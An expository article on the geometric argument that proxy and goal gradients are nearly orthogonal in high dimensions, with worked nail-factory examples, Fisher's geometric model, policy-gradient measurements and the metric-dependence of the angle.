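# Near-orthogonality of proxy and goal gradients in high-dimensional action spaces

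## What is the argument, and how nearly perpendicular are random directions?

When people want more of something that is hard to measure (the goal), they often try to raise something easier to measure (the proxy). Schools that want children to learn try to raise exam marks, and chatbot developers who want helpful answers try to raise the score that a trained model gives those answers. The near-orthogonality argument gives a geometrical reason to expect little from this. Roughly, when there are thousands of things to adjust, the change that raises the proxy fastest is almost perpendicular ("orthogonal") to the change that raises the goal fastest, so nearly all of the effort does nothing for the goal. The argument appears mostly in discussions of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, but its mathematics is older than that field and applies just as well to a factory.

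The broader problem is called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The best-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of an existing relationship between proxy and goal under optimization, and sorts these effects into four kinds. Selecting high values of a noisy proxy also selects high noise (regressional). Hard selection can push into a region where the old relationship no longer holds (extremal). An intervention can cut the causal link between proxy and goal (causal), and other people with their own goals can game the proxy (adversarial). The near-orthogonality argument is instead that the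 proxy and the goal were hardly related to begin with in the direction the optimizer moves.

### A nail factory with 10,000 settings

In an old story, Soviet planners rewarded factories for the number of nails they made and got huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment, works through the story in the post *Constructing Goodhart* (2019). A version with more adjustable variables shows the geometry more clearly.

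Suppose the factory has 10,000 settings, such as the width of each mould, the temperature at each point of the furnace, and the speed of each wire feed. Each setting is a number, so a complete configuration is a list of 10,000 numbers, or a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. This space is the action space, and n is its number of dimensions. Head office's goal, G, is the total usefulness of the nails made in a day. It can't measure G directly, so it uses the number of nails as a proxy, P.

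Each of the 10,000 settings has a rate at which the nail count changes when that setting alone changes slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient of P, written ∇P. It can be drawn as an arrow that points in the direction where the count rises fastest, with a length equal to the rate of that rise. The goal also has a gradient, ∇G, but nobody in the factory can compute it.

The cosine of the angle θ between the two arrows measures how far they agree:

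cos θ = (∇P · ∇G) / (|∇P| |∇G|)

The dot in the numerator means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and the bars mean length. A cosine of 1 means the arrows are parallel, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposed. A small step of length s along ∇P changes the goal by about s |∇G| cos θ, while a step of the same length along ∇G changes it by about s |∇G|. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the best available rate of improvement that a manager gets by following the nail count, so at a cosine of 0.01, usefulness rises a hundredth as fast as it could.

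Suppose there are only two settings, wire speed and mould size. One more notch of wire speed adds 3 nails a minute and one more notch of mould size removes 4, so ∇P = (3, −4). The same notches add 4 and 3 to usefulness, so ∇G = (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + (−4) × 3 = 0. A step along ∇P speeds up the wire and shrinks the mould, and usefulness loses as much from the smaller mould as it gains from the faster wire. The gradients are perpendicular because these two effects cancel, even though both settings matter a good deal to the goal, so describing a perpendicular direction as having "nothing to do with" the goal can mislead.

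### The argument in four steps

1. The action space has many dimensions.
2. The proxy's gradient is like a random direction relative to the goal's gradient.
3. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction.
4. So most of the proxy's gradient does nothing for the goal.

Premise 1 is usually easy to grant, though how many of the dimensions count is a separate question. Premise 3 is a theorem. Step 4 follows from the other three, at least for steps small enough that only the slopes matter. Premise 2 is the one in dispute. Nobody proves it, and it is odd on its face. Head office chose the nail count because factories that make more nails generally make more useful ones, so the choice was not random.

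### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

The angle between two gradients depends only on their directions, so we can scale every gradient to length 1. The possible directions then form the surface of a sphere in n dimensions. A random direction is a point drawn uniformly from that surface, which means that patches of equal area are equally likely to contain it.

Call the goal's direction v and hold it fixed, and let u be a random direction standing in for the proxy's. Since the draw favours no direction, it makes no difference where v points, and one may turn the whole sphere until v lies along the first axis. The cosine between u and v is then simply u₁, the first entry of u. Now u has length 1, so

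u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ² = 1.

No axis is special, so the n squares all have the same average. These averages add up to 1, so each is 1/n. The mean of cosine squared is therefore 1/n, and the typical size of the cosine (its root mean square) is 1/√n, which is 1/100 for the factory.

Cancellation also explains the 1/100 figure. The dot product of two unrelated directions in the factory is a sum of 10,000 small products, about half positive and half negative. They mostly cancel, like heads and tails in 10,000 coin tosses, where the two counts typically differ by about 100. If all the products had the same sign, the sum would be about 10,000 on the same scale, so cancellation shrinks it to about 1/100 of that.

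John D. Cook suggests picturing a globe. If the north pole represents the goal's direction, perpendicular directions run from the centre to the equator, and nearly perpendicular ones run to points near the equator. The tropics cover only part of an ordinary globe, but on a sphere of many dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a randomly chosen direction is very likely to be nearly perpendicular to the goal's.

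An average can hide a few large values, so it also matters how rare large cosines are. The probability that the cosine exceeds t in absolute value is at most 2exp(−nt²/2). The proof uses the solid ball of radius 1 and the round-based cone of points in it whose directions have cosine at least t with v. The cone's share of the ball's volume is the probability of drawing a direction that close to v. For t up to about 0.7, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²), centred at distance t from the origin along v. Volume in n dimensions grows as the n-th power of the radius, so the cone's share is at most (1 − t²)^(n/2), which is at most exp(−nt²/2). For larger t, a different small ball gives the same exponential bound. Directions with cosine at most −t are equally likely, which gives the factor of 2.

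This is an example of concentration of measure, the principle that a quantity which depends on many independent variables, but not too much on any one of them, is nearly constant. The case of the sphere goes back to Paul Lévy, and Vitali Milman turned the idea into a general tool in the early 1970s.

| n | Where that many numbers occur | Typical cosine, 1/√n | Matching angle | Chance that the cosine exceeds 0.1 in size |
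|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ordinary space | 0.58 | 54.7° | 90% |
| 100 | Cook's simulation of random pairs | 0.1 | 84.3° | about 32% |
| 10,000 | the nail factory | 0.01 | 89.4° | below 4 × 10⁻²² |
| 150,528 | a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels | 0.0026 | 89.85° | below 3 × 10⁻³²⁷ |
| 1,000,000,000 | the weights of a small language model | 0.00003 | 89.998° | below 10 to the power −2,171,472 |

The entries in the last column for n = 3 and n = 100 are calculated directly from the distribution, because the exponential bound is above 1 there and therefore uninformative. In three dimensions, every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. From 10,000 dimensions on, the bound is enough.

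Multiplying the number of dimensions by 100 makes the typical cosine only ten times smaller, but the chance of a cosine above any fixed size falls exponentially as dimensions are added. In the factory, a cosine of 0.01 is ordinary, 0.03 turns up about once in 370 draws, and 0.1 practically never occurs. A measured cosine of 0.1 between the gradients of the nail count and usefulness would therefore be overwhelming evidence against premise 2, even though the angle, 84 degrees, is close to perpendicular in everyday terms. A small cosine supports the claim of randomness only if it is about as small as 1/√n.

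The number of directions that can all be nearly perpendicular to one another also grows exponentially with n. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) notes that in three dimensions, every direction is within about 55 degrees of an axis. In the factory, the direction that turns all 10,000 knobs equally is 89.4 degrees from every axis. The bound above implies that if we draw seven billion random directions for the factory, the chance that any pair has a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value is less than one in a hundred. Seven billion people could therefore each have a different ideal of what the factory should do, with every pair of ideals nearly perpendicular.

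A random direction u is exactly as likely as its opposite −u, so the cosine is negative as often as it is positive, and its average is zero. If premise 2 were true, a small push for more nails would make the output slightly more useful half the time and slightly less useful the other half. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak Goodhart regime, in which further optimization of the proxy becomes useless, from a strong one, in which it drives the expected goal down. Perpendicularity by itself implies only the weak regime.

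### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the proxy's gradient u is drawn independently of the goal's gradient v and is equally likely to point in any direction. The goal's gradient can point anywhere, because only u has to be random.

Both assumptions hold by construction in a neural network before training, when engineers set its weights to random numbers chosen independently of the features it will later have to learn. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* concludes, as expected, that these weights start out almost orthogonal to the hidden features. Proxies differ from random weights because people choose them, or fit them to data, precisely so that they will not be independent of the goal.

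The absence of a favoured direction is the less delicate of the two assumptions, and it can be relaxed. If every setting affects the nail count equally strongly, and a fair coin decides whether turning each one up makes more nails or fewer, the gradient always points towards a corner of a cube. Some directions are then favoured, but the same bound, 2exp(−nt²/2), still holds. The result breaks when some settings matter much more than others. If ten master controls carry nearly all of the influence on both the nail count and the usefulness, the two gradients effectively lie in ten dimensions, and the typical cosine is 0.32 however many other settings the factory has.

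Independence is where the real trouble lies, and there are at least three ways for it to fail.

The most obvious is that the proxy contains the goal. In *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, a 2019 discussion thread, John Maxwell supposes that the proxy is the goal plus some unrelated error, P = G + E. Then ∇P = ∇G + ∇E, and the proxy's gradient stays correlated with the goal's even when the error's gradient is typically larger. If ∇E is a random direction, it is nearly perpendicular to ∇G, and when it is r times as long as ∇G, the cosine between the proxy and goal gradients is about 1/√(1 + r²). That is 0.71 when the error is as steep as the goal and 0.1 when it is ten times as steep. For the factory's cosine to fall to the random level of 0.01, the error would have to be a hundred times as steep. So premise 3 can be true and still count in the proxy's favour, because it makes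 the error's gradient nearly perpendicular to the goal's. Maxwell cautions that the error has to stay roughly constant in magnitude, and that for a machine-learning model it probably grows on inputs unlike the training data. Whether proxies fitted to data look like goal plus unrelated error, in their slopes as well as their values, needs separate evidence.

A proxy can also leave out some of what the goal depends on. *Against Proxy*, a 2026 philosophy paper, models the true value of an outcome as a function of n features and the proxy as a function of only k < n of them. Suppose the features are the factory's settings, and the goal depends about equally on all 10,000 while the proxy depends on just 100. The proxy's gradient is then zero in 9,900 components, and its cosine with the goal's gradient is at most √(100/10,000), or 0.1. If the proxy weights those 100 settings exactly as the goal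 does, the cosine equals 0.1, which is an angle of 84 degrees. This angle doesn't depend on randomness, and the cosine is reliably positive, so a manager who follows such a proxy makes slow progress toward the goal.

The last failure is more troubling, and it comes from Wentworth's nail factory example. Wentworth argues that if the factory starts from random settings, a change that raises the number of nails is as likely to help their other qualities as to harm them, as premise 2 assumes. The moulds might be so large that the nails are useless, in which case shrinking them improves both number and size. But real factories do not start from random settings. Managers make changes that improve one indicator without worsening the others as soon as they notice them, so the changes that remain are trade-offs. At that point, which economists call Pareto optimal, no indicator can improve without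 another getting worse.

Suppose that usefulness depends only on the number and size of the nails, and that the settings are free to move either way. At a Pareto optimum, the gradients of number and size must point in exactly opposite directions, since otherwise some small change would improve both. The gradient of usefulness is a mixture of those two, so it lies along the same line. Its cosine with the gradient of nail count is therefore +1 when the factory makes too few nails and −1 when it makes too many, whether there are two dimensions or 10,000. If strength is added as a third indicator, the gradients are still confined to a plane. Earlier optimization has made the gradients of nail count and usefulness related, so the sign of their cosine is no longer random. Wentworth expects that pushing such a factory to make more nails may help for a while, if its managers had been needless perfectionists,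 but will do harm if they keep at it.

### Who has argued in this way

The gradient version of the argument circulates informally and has no standard statement. The closest written version is a comment under a blog post, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces a paper for a 2024 machine-learning conference. The post describes each possible behaviour of an agent by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. In that description every reward function is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and the disagreement between a proxy reward and the true one can be expressed as a single angle. One commenter, whose doctoral work included theorems about power-seeking in AI, concluded that if reward functions are chosen uniformly at random, almost any two of them will be nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, so Goodhart's law becomes the general case. This is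 the clearest written version of premise 2, but the commenter did not believe the premise and, in the same sentence, called the random choice "an extremely dubious assumption!"

Wentworth objected under the same post that angles are the wrong thing to look at. If a proxy stays within a small ε of the goal everywhere, then maximizing the proxy gives a goal value at most 2ε below the best possible. In the standard cases, however, the proxy stops being even approximately right once the optimizer leaves familiar conditions, as happened when British officials paid for dead snakes and people began farming snakes. On this view, what matters is how the proxy behaves far from the starting point, and its initial slope is nearly irrelevant. This is a good objection to treating near-orthogonality as a complete account of Goodhart's law, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim about what each step accomplishes.

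The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a related but looser argument in the essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). The essay discusses the view, which it traces to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that human value is fragile, so very powerful optimization for something slightly different from what people value will produce a result worth almost nothing. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, two utility functions may agree closely within the limited range of options that people have examined. Extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where the agreement breaks down, so the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function should be expected to score only as well as a random outcome on the right one. Slightly wrong optimization then seems likely to push the world in an "as-good-as-random direction". Carlsmith says that this argument is not airtight, and that its defenders need to explain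 more fully when and why the correlation fails.

The gradient argument resembles premise 2, but it concerns the direction in which a local search starts, whereas Carlsmith's picture concerns where an unlimited search ends up. A search that follows the proxy could start well aligned with the goal and end somewhere random, or start nearly perpendicular to it and later move towards something good.

Carlsmith also raises a difficulty that applies almost unchanged to gradients. The fragility argument covers any difference in values, however small, so it applies to humans relative to one another as much as to machines. Premise 2 has the same problem if it is meant to cover every imperfect proxy. Two engineers at the nail factory who disagree slightly about how much a nail's length matters each have an imperfect proxy for what the other wants. If imperfection alone were enough to make a gradient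 random, their recommendations for the 10,000 settings would be perpendicular to within a degree, despite how little they disagree.

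## What does a nearly perpendicular push do to the goal?

Suppose premise 2 is true, and the gradient of the nail count is almost perpendicular to the gradient of usefulness. For very short steps, it follows that most of the push does nothing for the goal. Over longer steps, the goal's slope changes along the way, and a push that starts out harmless can end up doing a great deal of damage. The push can also help the goal much more than a small positive cosine suggests, if the factory keeps correcting its direction.

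### Slope and curvature

Let u be an arrow of length 1 along the proxy's gradient, and let the factory take a step of length s in that direction. The goal then changes by about

s |∇G| cos θ + ½ s² uᵀHu.

The first part is the first-order effect, which comes from the goal's slope, and the second is the second-order effect, which comes from its curvature. H is a 10,000 × 10,000 table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the goal's slope in setting i changes as setting j increases. Multiplying each entry by uᵢ and uⱼ and adding the results gives uᵀHu, the curvature along the step. It is negative if the goal bends downwards, as it does near a peak, and positive if it bends upwards.

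If u is a random direction, the slope part has a typical size of s |∇G| / √n and is as likely to harm as to help. In the curvature part, the product uᵢuⱼ averages zero whenever i and j differ, because the two entries have opposite signs as often as the same sign, while uᵢ² averages 1/n. Only the diagonal of the table survives the averaging, so the curvature part averages

½ s² × trace(H) / n,

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Trace(H)/n is the goal's average curvature per setting, and it need not shrink as the factory gains settings. For a goal of given steepness, going from ten settings to 10,000 makes the slope part about 32 times smaller and leaves the curvature part as large as it was. In a space of many dimensions, then, what a random push does to the goal is mostly a matter of curvature, unless the step is very short.

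The sign of that effect depends on the factory's current settings. If usefulness curves upwards in as many settings as it curves downwards, the trace is near zero and the effects roughly cancel on average. If usefulness is a linear function of the settings, H is zero and a perpendicular push has no effect on usefulness, however far it goes. But a factory that people have spent years tuning is probably near a peak in most of its settings, where the average curvature is negative.

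### One push in a fixed direction

The simplest goal with a peak is G = −½D², where D is the distance between the factory's present configuration and the best one. The shortfall, ½D², is a bowl with the best configuration at the bottom. The goal's gradient points straight at that configuration and has length D, and the curvature is −1 in every direction, so the two-part formula is exact:

change in G = s D cos θ − ½ s².

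The gain is largest at s = D cos θ, where the factory is as close to the best configuration as it can get by moving in that direction. The gain there is ½D² cos²θ, so moving in one fixed direction can close at most a fraction cos²θ of the shortfall. A step twice as long gains nothing, and any step longer than that does net harm. If cos θ is zero or negative, every step does harm.

Suppose the factory is 100 units from its best configuration, which makes the shortfall 5,000, and the cosine between the proxy and goal gradients is 0.01. The best step along the proxy gradient is one unit long and reduces the shortfall by 0.5, or one part in ten thousand. A manager who instead moves 100 units, which would reach the best configuration if the direction were right, nearly doubles the shortfall, from 5,000 to 9,900.

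### Fisher's geometric model

Evolutionary biologists have used this geometry since 1930, when Ronald Fisher published *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. In Fisher's geometric model, an organism is a point in a space of n traits, its fitness falls with distance from the best combination of traits, and a mutation is a step of length s in a random direction. The mutation helps if it ends closer to the optimum than it began. By the formula above, that happens when cos θ is larger than s/(2D). In many dimensions the cosine of a random direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, so

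chance that the mutation helps ≈ 1 − Φ(s√n / 2D),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Fisher compared the organism to a microscope that is slightly out of focus. A tiny random adjustment has nearly an even chance of sharpening the image, and a large one has almost none.

For the factory with 10,000 settings, 100 units from its best configuration, the numbers are as follows.

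| Length of the step | Change in the goal if the cosine is 0.01 | Chance that a step in a random direction helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.095 | 48% |
| 1 | +0.5 | 31% |
| 2 | 0 | 16% |
| 4 | −4 | 2.3% |
| 10 | −40 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 100 | −4,900 | below 10⁻⁶²⁴ |

So a random push helps about half the time only if it is much shorter than 2D/√n, which is two units here. A ten-unit step is almost certain to make the nails less useful, even though it is only a tenth as long as the distance to the best configuration.

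### Small gains can add up

Now suppose the factory takes many steps, working out a new direction after each one, and each direction has the same small positive cosine c with the goal's gradient. A step of the best length removes a fraction c² of the remaining shortfall, so the fraction left after t steps is (1 − c²)ᵗ, or roughly exp(−c²t). The shortfall therefore falls to 37% of its original size in about 1/c² steps.

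With c = 0.01, that takes 10,000 steps. Half the shortfall is gone after about 6,900 steps and 99% after about 46,000. The steps get shorter as the factory approaches its goal, and their lengths add up to 2D/c, which is 200 times the straight-line distance. The factory still reaches its goal, even though nearly all of its movement is sideways. The step length doesn't have to be exactly right. A step half the best length achieves three quarters of the best step's gain, but a step more than twice the best length makes things worse.

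Progress depends on the cosine staying positive. In the factory, 0.01 is also the typical size of a random cosine, but random cosines are negative half the time. If the factory takes 10,000 one-unit steps, each in a fresh random direction, the slope effects average out and the curvature adds half a unit to the shortfall per step, so on average the shortfall doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If the cosine is reliably +0.01 and the steps are the best length, the shortfall instead falls from 5,000 to about 1,840. Taking 10,000 one-unit steps in a single fixed perpendicular direction is far worse than either, because it moves the factory 10,000 units sideways and increases the shortfall ten-thousandfold.

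A low cosine can therefore come from random error, which changes at each step, or from systematic error, which stays the same. The sideways movements from random error largely cancel, while the small component towards the goal accumulates. With systematic error, the sideways movements accumulate too. A fixed proxy such as the nail count has at least some systematic error, because more accurate data on the number of nails does not make the count a better measure of usefulness.

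Evolution can make progress with mutations in random directions because natural selection tests each one on fitness itself and removes most of the harmful ones, whereas head office cannot test a change for usefulness. Even with that check, progress is slow when the number of traits, n, is large. If a helpful mutation has a cosine of the typical random size and is about the best length, it closes roughly 1/n of the remaining gap to the optimum. In *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity* (2000), H. Allen Orr calculated that the rate of adaptation in Fisher's model falls at least as fast as 1/n, a considerably steeper decline than Fisher's own analysis had suggested.

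### Learning from nearly perpendicular gradients

Engineers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn reward, routinely get good results by following gradients nearly perpendicular to the goal's gradient. The program's behaviour, called its policy, depends on the weights of a neural network. The policy gradient is the direction of change in those weights that raises expected reward fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the training software estimates it from a limited number of trials. Here expected reward is the goal, and the estimate serves as the proxy's gradient.

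In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested these estimates against an approximation of the true gradient made from about ten million samples. Each estimate used about 2,000 samples, a normal number for a training step at the time. The cosines between the estimates and the approximation were low, and some were zero or negative, yet the agents improved, which seemed puzzling at the time. The estimates also got worse as training went on and as tasks became harder, according to the summary in *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (Hu, Pi and colleagues, 2019).

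The 1/c² rule removes much of the puzzle, and newer measurements make it possible to put numbers on it. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximated the true policy gradient from about two million trials in two simulated control tasks, one of which, HalfCheetah, is to make a two-legged robot run. They found that the expected cosine closely follows

c / √(1 + ν/B),

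where B is the number of trials in a batch. The noise scale ν is the variance of the estimate from one trial, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. The ceiling c is the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient, so it is 1 for a method without systematic error. Predictions from this formula had a median error of only 0.003 in HalfCheetah. It is the same relation as for a proxy that equals the goal plus unrelated error, with √(ν/B) as the relative steepness of the error.

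For GRPO, a training method that compares trials from the same starting point, the noise scale in HalfCheetah rose from 144 to 4,032 as trial length increased from 5 actions to 200. In the simpler task of balancing a pendulum, it rose from 13 to 533. With a noise scale of 4,032 and no systematic error, the expected cosine is about 0.03 for a batch of 4 trials, 0.125 for 64, and 0.97 for 65,536.

On the bowl, with the noise scale held fixed, many low-cosine steps can use fewer trials than one high-cosine step. One step based on 65,536 trials removes about 94% of the shortfall. A step based on 64 trials removes only 1/64 of the remaining shortfall, but about 180 such steps reach the same point with fewer than 12,000 trials in total. Halving a small batch roughly halves the squared cosine and so doubles the number of steps, which leaves the total number of trials about the same. Real reward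 landscapes are not bowls, and the noise scale rises where the gradient flattens out, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

Researchers often judge gradient estimates by comparing them with one another instead of with the true gradient, which makes the estimates look worse than they are. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) does this with sets of 30 estimates for a simulated hopping robot. If two estimates each have a cosine of 0.125 with the true gradient and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is only about 0.016, the square of 0.125. The robot still learned its task, and the paper concludes that the estimates were good enough.

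A better cosine does not always go with better learning, however. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2018 analysis on robot tasks in which the network controlled the joints by torque, velocity or position. For a simulated reaching arm, the versions that learned better had worse gradient estimates. Part of the reason may be that successful agents get closer to an optimum, where the landscape is flatter and small errors change the estimated direction a lot. Raising the batch size from 64 samples to 100,000 made the arm learn faster and end up better under position and velocity control, but it still did badly under torque control. The cosine is therefore one of several influences on progress, and comparing cosines between different tasks is a poor way to predict which agent will do better.

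Hu and colleagues offer another reason why rough estimates suffice. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same situation. If an update makes every action with a positive advantage more likely and every action with a negative one less likely, the new policy is at least as good as the old. This result is exact and holds whatever the sizes of the changes, so the estimates only need the right sign. But they need it for every action in every situation, and Hu and colleagues concede that a neural network can hardly satisfy so many conditions at once.

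As the bowl suggests, larger batches can make up for noise but not for systematic error. Many training methods use a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, to reduce noise in the gradient estimates. A critic that predicts badly also tilts their average away from the true gradient, which lowers the ceiling c. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO, which has no critic, with PPO, which has one. In HalfCheetah, PPO's estimates were usually less noisy, but their average was further from the true gradient at every checkpoint. When the researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied with every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. These runs used an optimizer that rescales each update, so the geometry applies to them only loosely, but the pattern was the same.

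PPO has a second source of systematic error because it takes several steps on one set of trials. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) proves that this error stays small as long as the policy remains close to the one that produced the trials. Collecting new trials then resets the error. Head office can't fix the nail count this way, because more data would not make the count a better measure of usefulness. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor precedent for fixed proxies. Its success shows that a small cosine is not in itself an obstacle when the errors are mostly fresh.

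### When the sideways part does harm at once

By definition, movement perpendicular to ∇G has no first-order effect on the goal. But a push along ∇P produces a step along ∇P only if the factory can move in any direction. If all the features of the nails draw on one budget, adding to one feature takes from the others, and the factory's actual step is no longer along ∇P.

Suppose the factory has a fixed number of working hours, all spent on features that make nails useful, and the proxy covers only some of those features. An optimizer takes hours from the omitted features only because the total is fixed. Each hour it moves changes usefulness by the value of an hour on the covered features minus the value of an hour on the omitted ones. If an extra hour is worth 2 on nail count, which the proxy covers, and 3 on straightness, which it omits, each hour moved lowers usefulness by 1. This loss comes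 from the goal's slope, so even the smallest step causes it. Diminishing returns increase the loss per hour as more hours move, because an extra hour becomes worth more on the neglected features and less on the favoured ones.

In 2020, the AI researchers Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain assumptions, any optimization that converges to the proxy's maximum drives every feature the proxy omits to its lowest possible value. Neth restates the theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The theorem assumes that each feature has a lowest possible value and that the proxy rises with every feature it covers. It also assumes that a cost function, which increases with every feature, limits which combinations of features are possible.

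The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some omitted feature is still above its minimum when the proxy is at its maximum. Lowering that feature slightly frees some of the budget without changing the proxy. Using the freed budget to increase a covered feature then raises the proxy, so it was not at its maximum.

Neth illustrates this with a world that has two valuable features, happiness x and beauty y. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can be negative, and the budget limits 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. At the starting point (3, 3), the goal is 6 and part of the budget is unused. Raising x alone at first increases the goal to about 6.58, and the cosine between the direction of travel and the goal's gradient is 0.71. The budget is then used up, so raising x further means reducing y, initially by 1.5 units for each unit of x. The cosine drops to −0.20 and keeps falling to about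 −0.67 as y approaches zero, where the goal is 4.25. The highest attainable value of the goal is 6.64.

A small initial angle between the proxy and the goal therefore does not protect the features the proxy omits. A proxy that covers 9,999 of 10,000 equally weighted features has a cosine of 0.99995 with the goal, yet by the theorem, optimizing it still drives the last feature to its minimum. The harm depends on how bad it is to lose that feature completely, which the initial angle does not measure.

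The happiness example changes when the budget runs out, because from then on it involves the same kind of trade-offs as Wentworth's well-run nail factory. *Constructing Goodhart* also describes settings that avoid the problem. Adding a nail machine affects only the number of nails, so the nail count is a good guide to how many machines to order. Mould shape affects both the number and size of the nails, so the count is a poor guide to which shape to use. Whether the sideways part of a step does harm therefore depends on which setting is changed, even within the same factory.

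The theorem assumes the trade-offs that cause the trouble. Its cost function rises with every feature, so lowering one feature always leaves room in the budget to raise another. This is often false, because many of the things people value rise and fall together across the states they can actually reach. The theorem also describes only the end of the process and puts no limit on how long it takes. It is best read as a result about what happens if a shared budget binds and the optimizer can move every feature separately.

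Even then, driving the omitted features to their minimum is not always bad for the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of the goal, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy can push the goal below any given level if the minimum of some omitted feature is low enough. Neth finds the condition too weak because real minimums may not be that low. For example, pursuing happiness in the same way from (2, 2) raises the goal from 4 to 4.25. Neth also finds the condition too strong because it excludes every goal that has a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly fail for such goals too.

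Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best attainable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. When it holds, maximizing the proxy never achieves the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. When Actual Balance holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The start at (3, 3) satisfies this condition, but the start at (2, 2) does not.

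For the nail factory, Actual Balance is easy to believe. Its nails today are at least somewhat strong, and no number of nails that snap under the hammer would make up for losing that strength. For such cases, Neth suggests stopping optimization when the goal starts to fall. Head office would have to know whether usefulness is rising or falling, though it wouldn't need to measure it exactly, and the effects of a change may take a while to show.

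## In which space should the angle be measured, and how many dimensions count?

The cosine between two gradients depends on the units of the settings. In the factory whose only settings were wire speed and mould size, the gradients (3, −4) and (4, 3) were perpendicular. If the manager relabels the wire-speed dial so that one unit is ten notches instead of one, the machines don't change, but a unit of wire speed has ten times the effect on both quantities. The gradients become (30, −4) and (40, 3), which are nearly parallel.

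| Unit of wire speed | Unit of mould size | ∇P | ∇G | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 notch | 1 notch | (3, −4) | (4, 3) | 0 | 90° |
| 2 notches | 1 notch | (6, −4) | (8, 3) | 0.58 | 54° |
| 10 notches | 1 notch | (30, −4) | (40, 3) | 0.98 | 12° |
| 1 notch | 10 notches | (3, −40) | (4, 30) | −0.98 | 168° |

The new label also changes the effect on the factory when a manager follows the gradient. In single notches, a step along ∇P did not change usefulness. With the ten-notch unit, the step is along (30, −4), and usefulness rises because the step adds 300 notches of wire speed, instead of 3, for every 4 it takes off the mould.

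Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, point out that theories of the brain often overlook the choice of how to measure distance. The steepest direction is the one that gives the greatest rise for a step of fixed length, so it is undefined until we choose how to measure the length of a step that changes both a speed and a size. Dividing each setting by its average or maximum removes the physical units, but the choice of divisor is just as arbitrary. The problem remains even when all the settings have the same units. A mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours will choose a different route if the map is sheared.

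A sheared map corresponds to new settings that are mixtures of the old ones. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) gives the general rule for such changes. The cosine between u and v becomes

uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv),

where M is a table of numbers that depends only on the change of coordinates. If M is the identity, this is the ordinary cosine.

If coordinates can mix settings freely, any two gradients that do not lie on one line can be given any cosine c strictly between −1 and 1. Let P and G be small changes in the nail count and in usefulness, and define new coordinates y₁ = P and y₂ = (G − cP)/√(1 − c²). Then G = c y₁ + √(1 − c²) y₂, so the gradient of P is (1, 0), the gradient of G is (c, √(1 − c²)), and their cosine is c. Any further coordinates that complete the set have no effect on either gradient. Choosing c = 0 makes the nail count and usefulness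 themselves the axes, so their gradients are perpendicular by construction. Changing the units of each setting separately gives less freedom, and cannot make the cosine negative if every setting moves both quantities in the same direction.

Changing the units does not change the effect of a particular action. Turning a dial by a given amount adds the same number of nails and the same usefulness, however the dial is labeled. So if the two gradients do not lie on one line, then in any units some small action raises the nail count and lowers usefulness, and another raises both. Conflict is ruled out only when the gradients point exactly the same way, and every gain in one is a loss in the other only when they are exactly opposed. Between those extremes, the size of the angle depends on the units.

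Head office can therefore interpret a cosine of 0.01 only if it knows the rule by which the factory chooses its steps. It makes sense to measure the angle in the units the optimizer uses to measure its steps. If the factory turns each dial in proportion to its effect per notch, the right unit is the notch. If a large change to the furnace costs more than a large change to a wire feed, and the factory gets as many extra nails as it can for a fixed cost, the right unit is cost. For a model that assigns probabilities, Surace and colleagues mention another option, which is to measure a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the parameters.

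### Effective dimension

A change of units can also undo near-orthogonality in the full factory. Suppose both gradients are random, with a typical cosine of 0.01, and the manager starts recording one furnace temperature in thousands of degrees instead of degrees. That setting's slope becomes a thousand times larger in both gradients. If its slopes were of ordinary size before, the cosine is now about 0.99 or −0.99, because this one dimension out of 10,000 almost entirely determines it.

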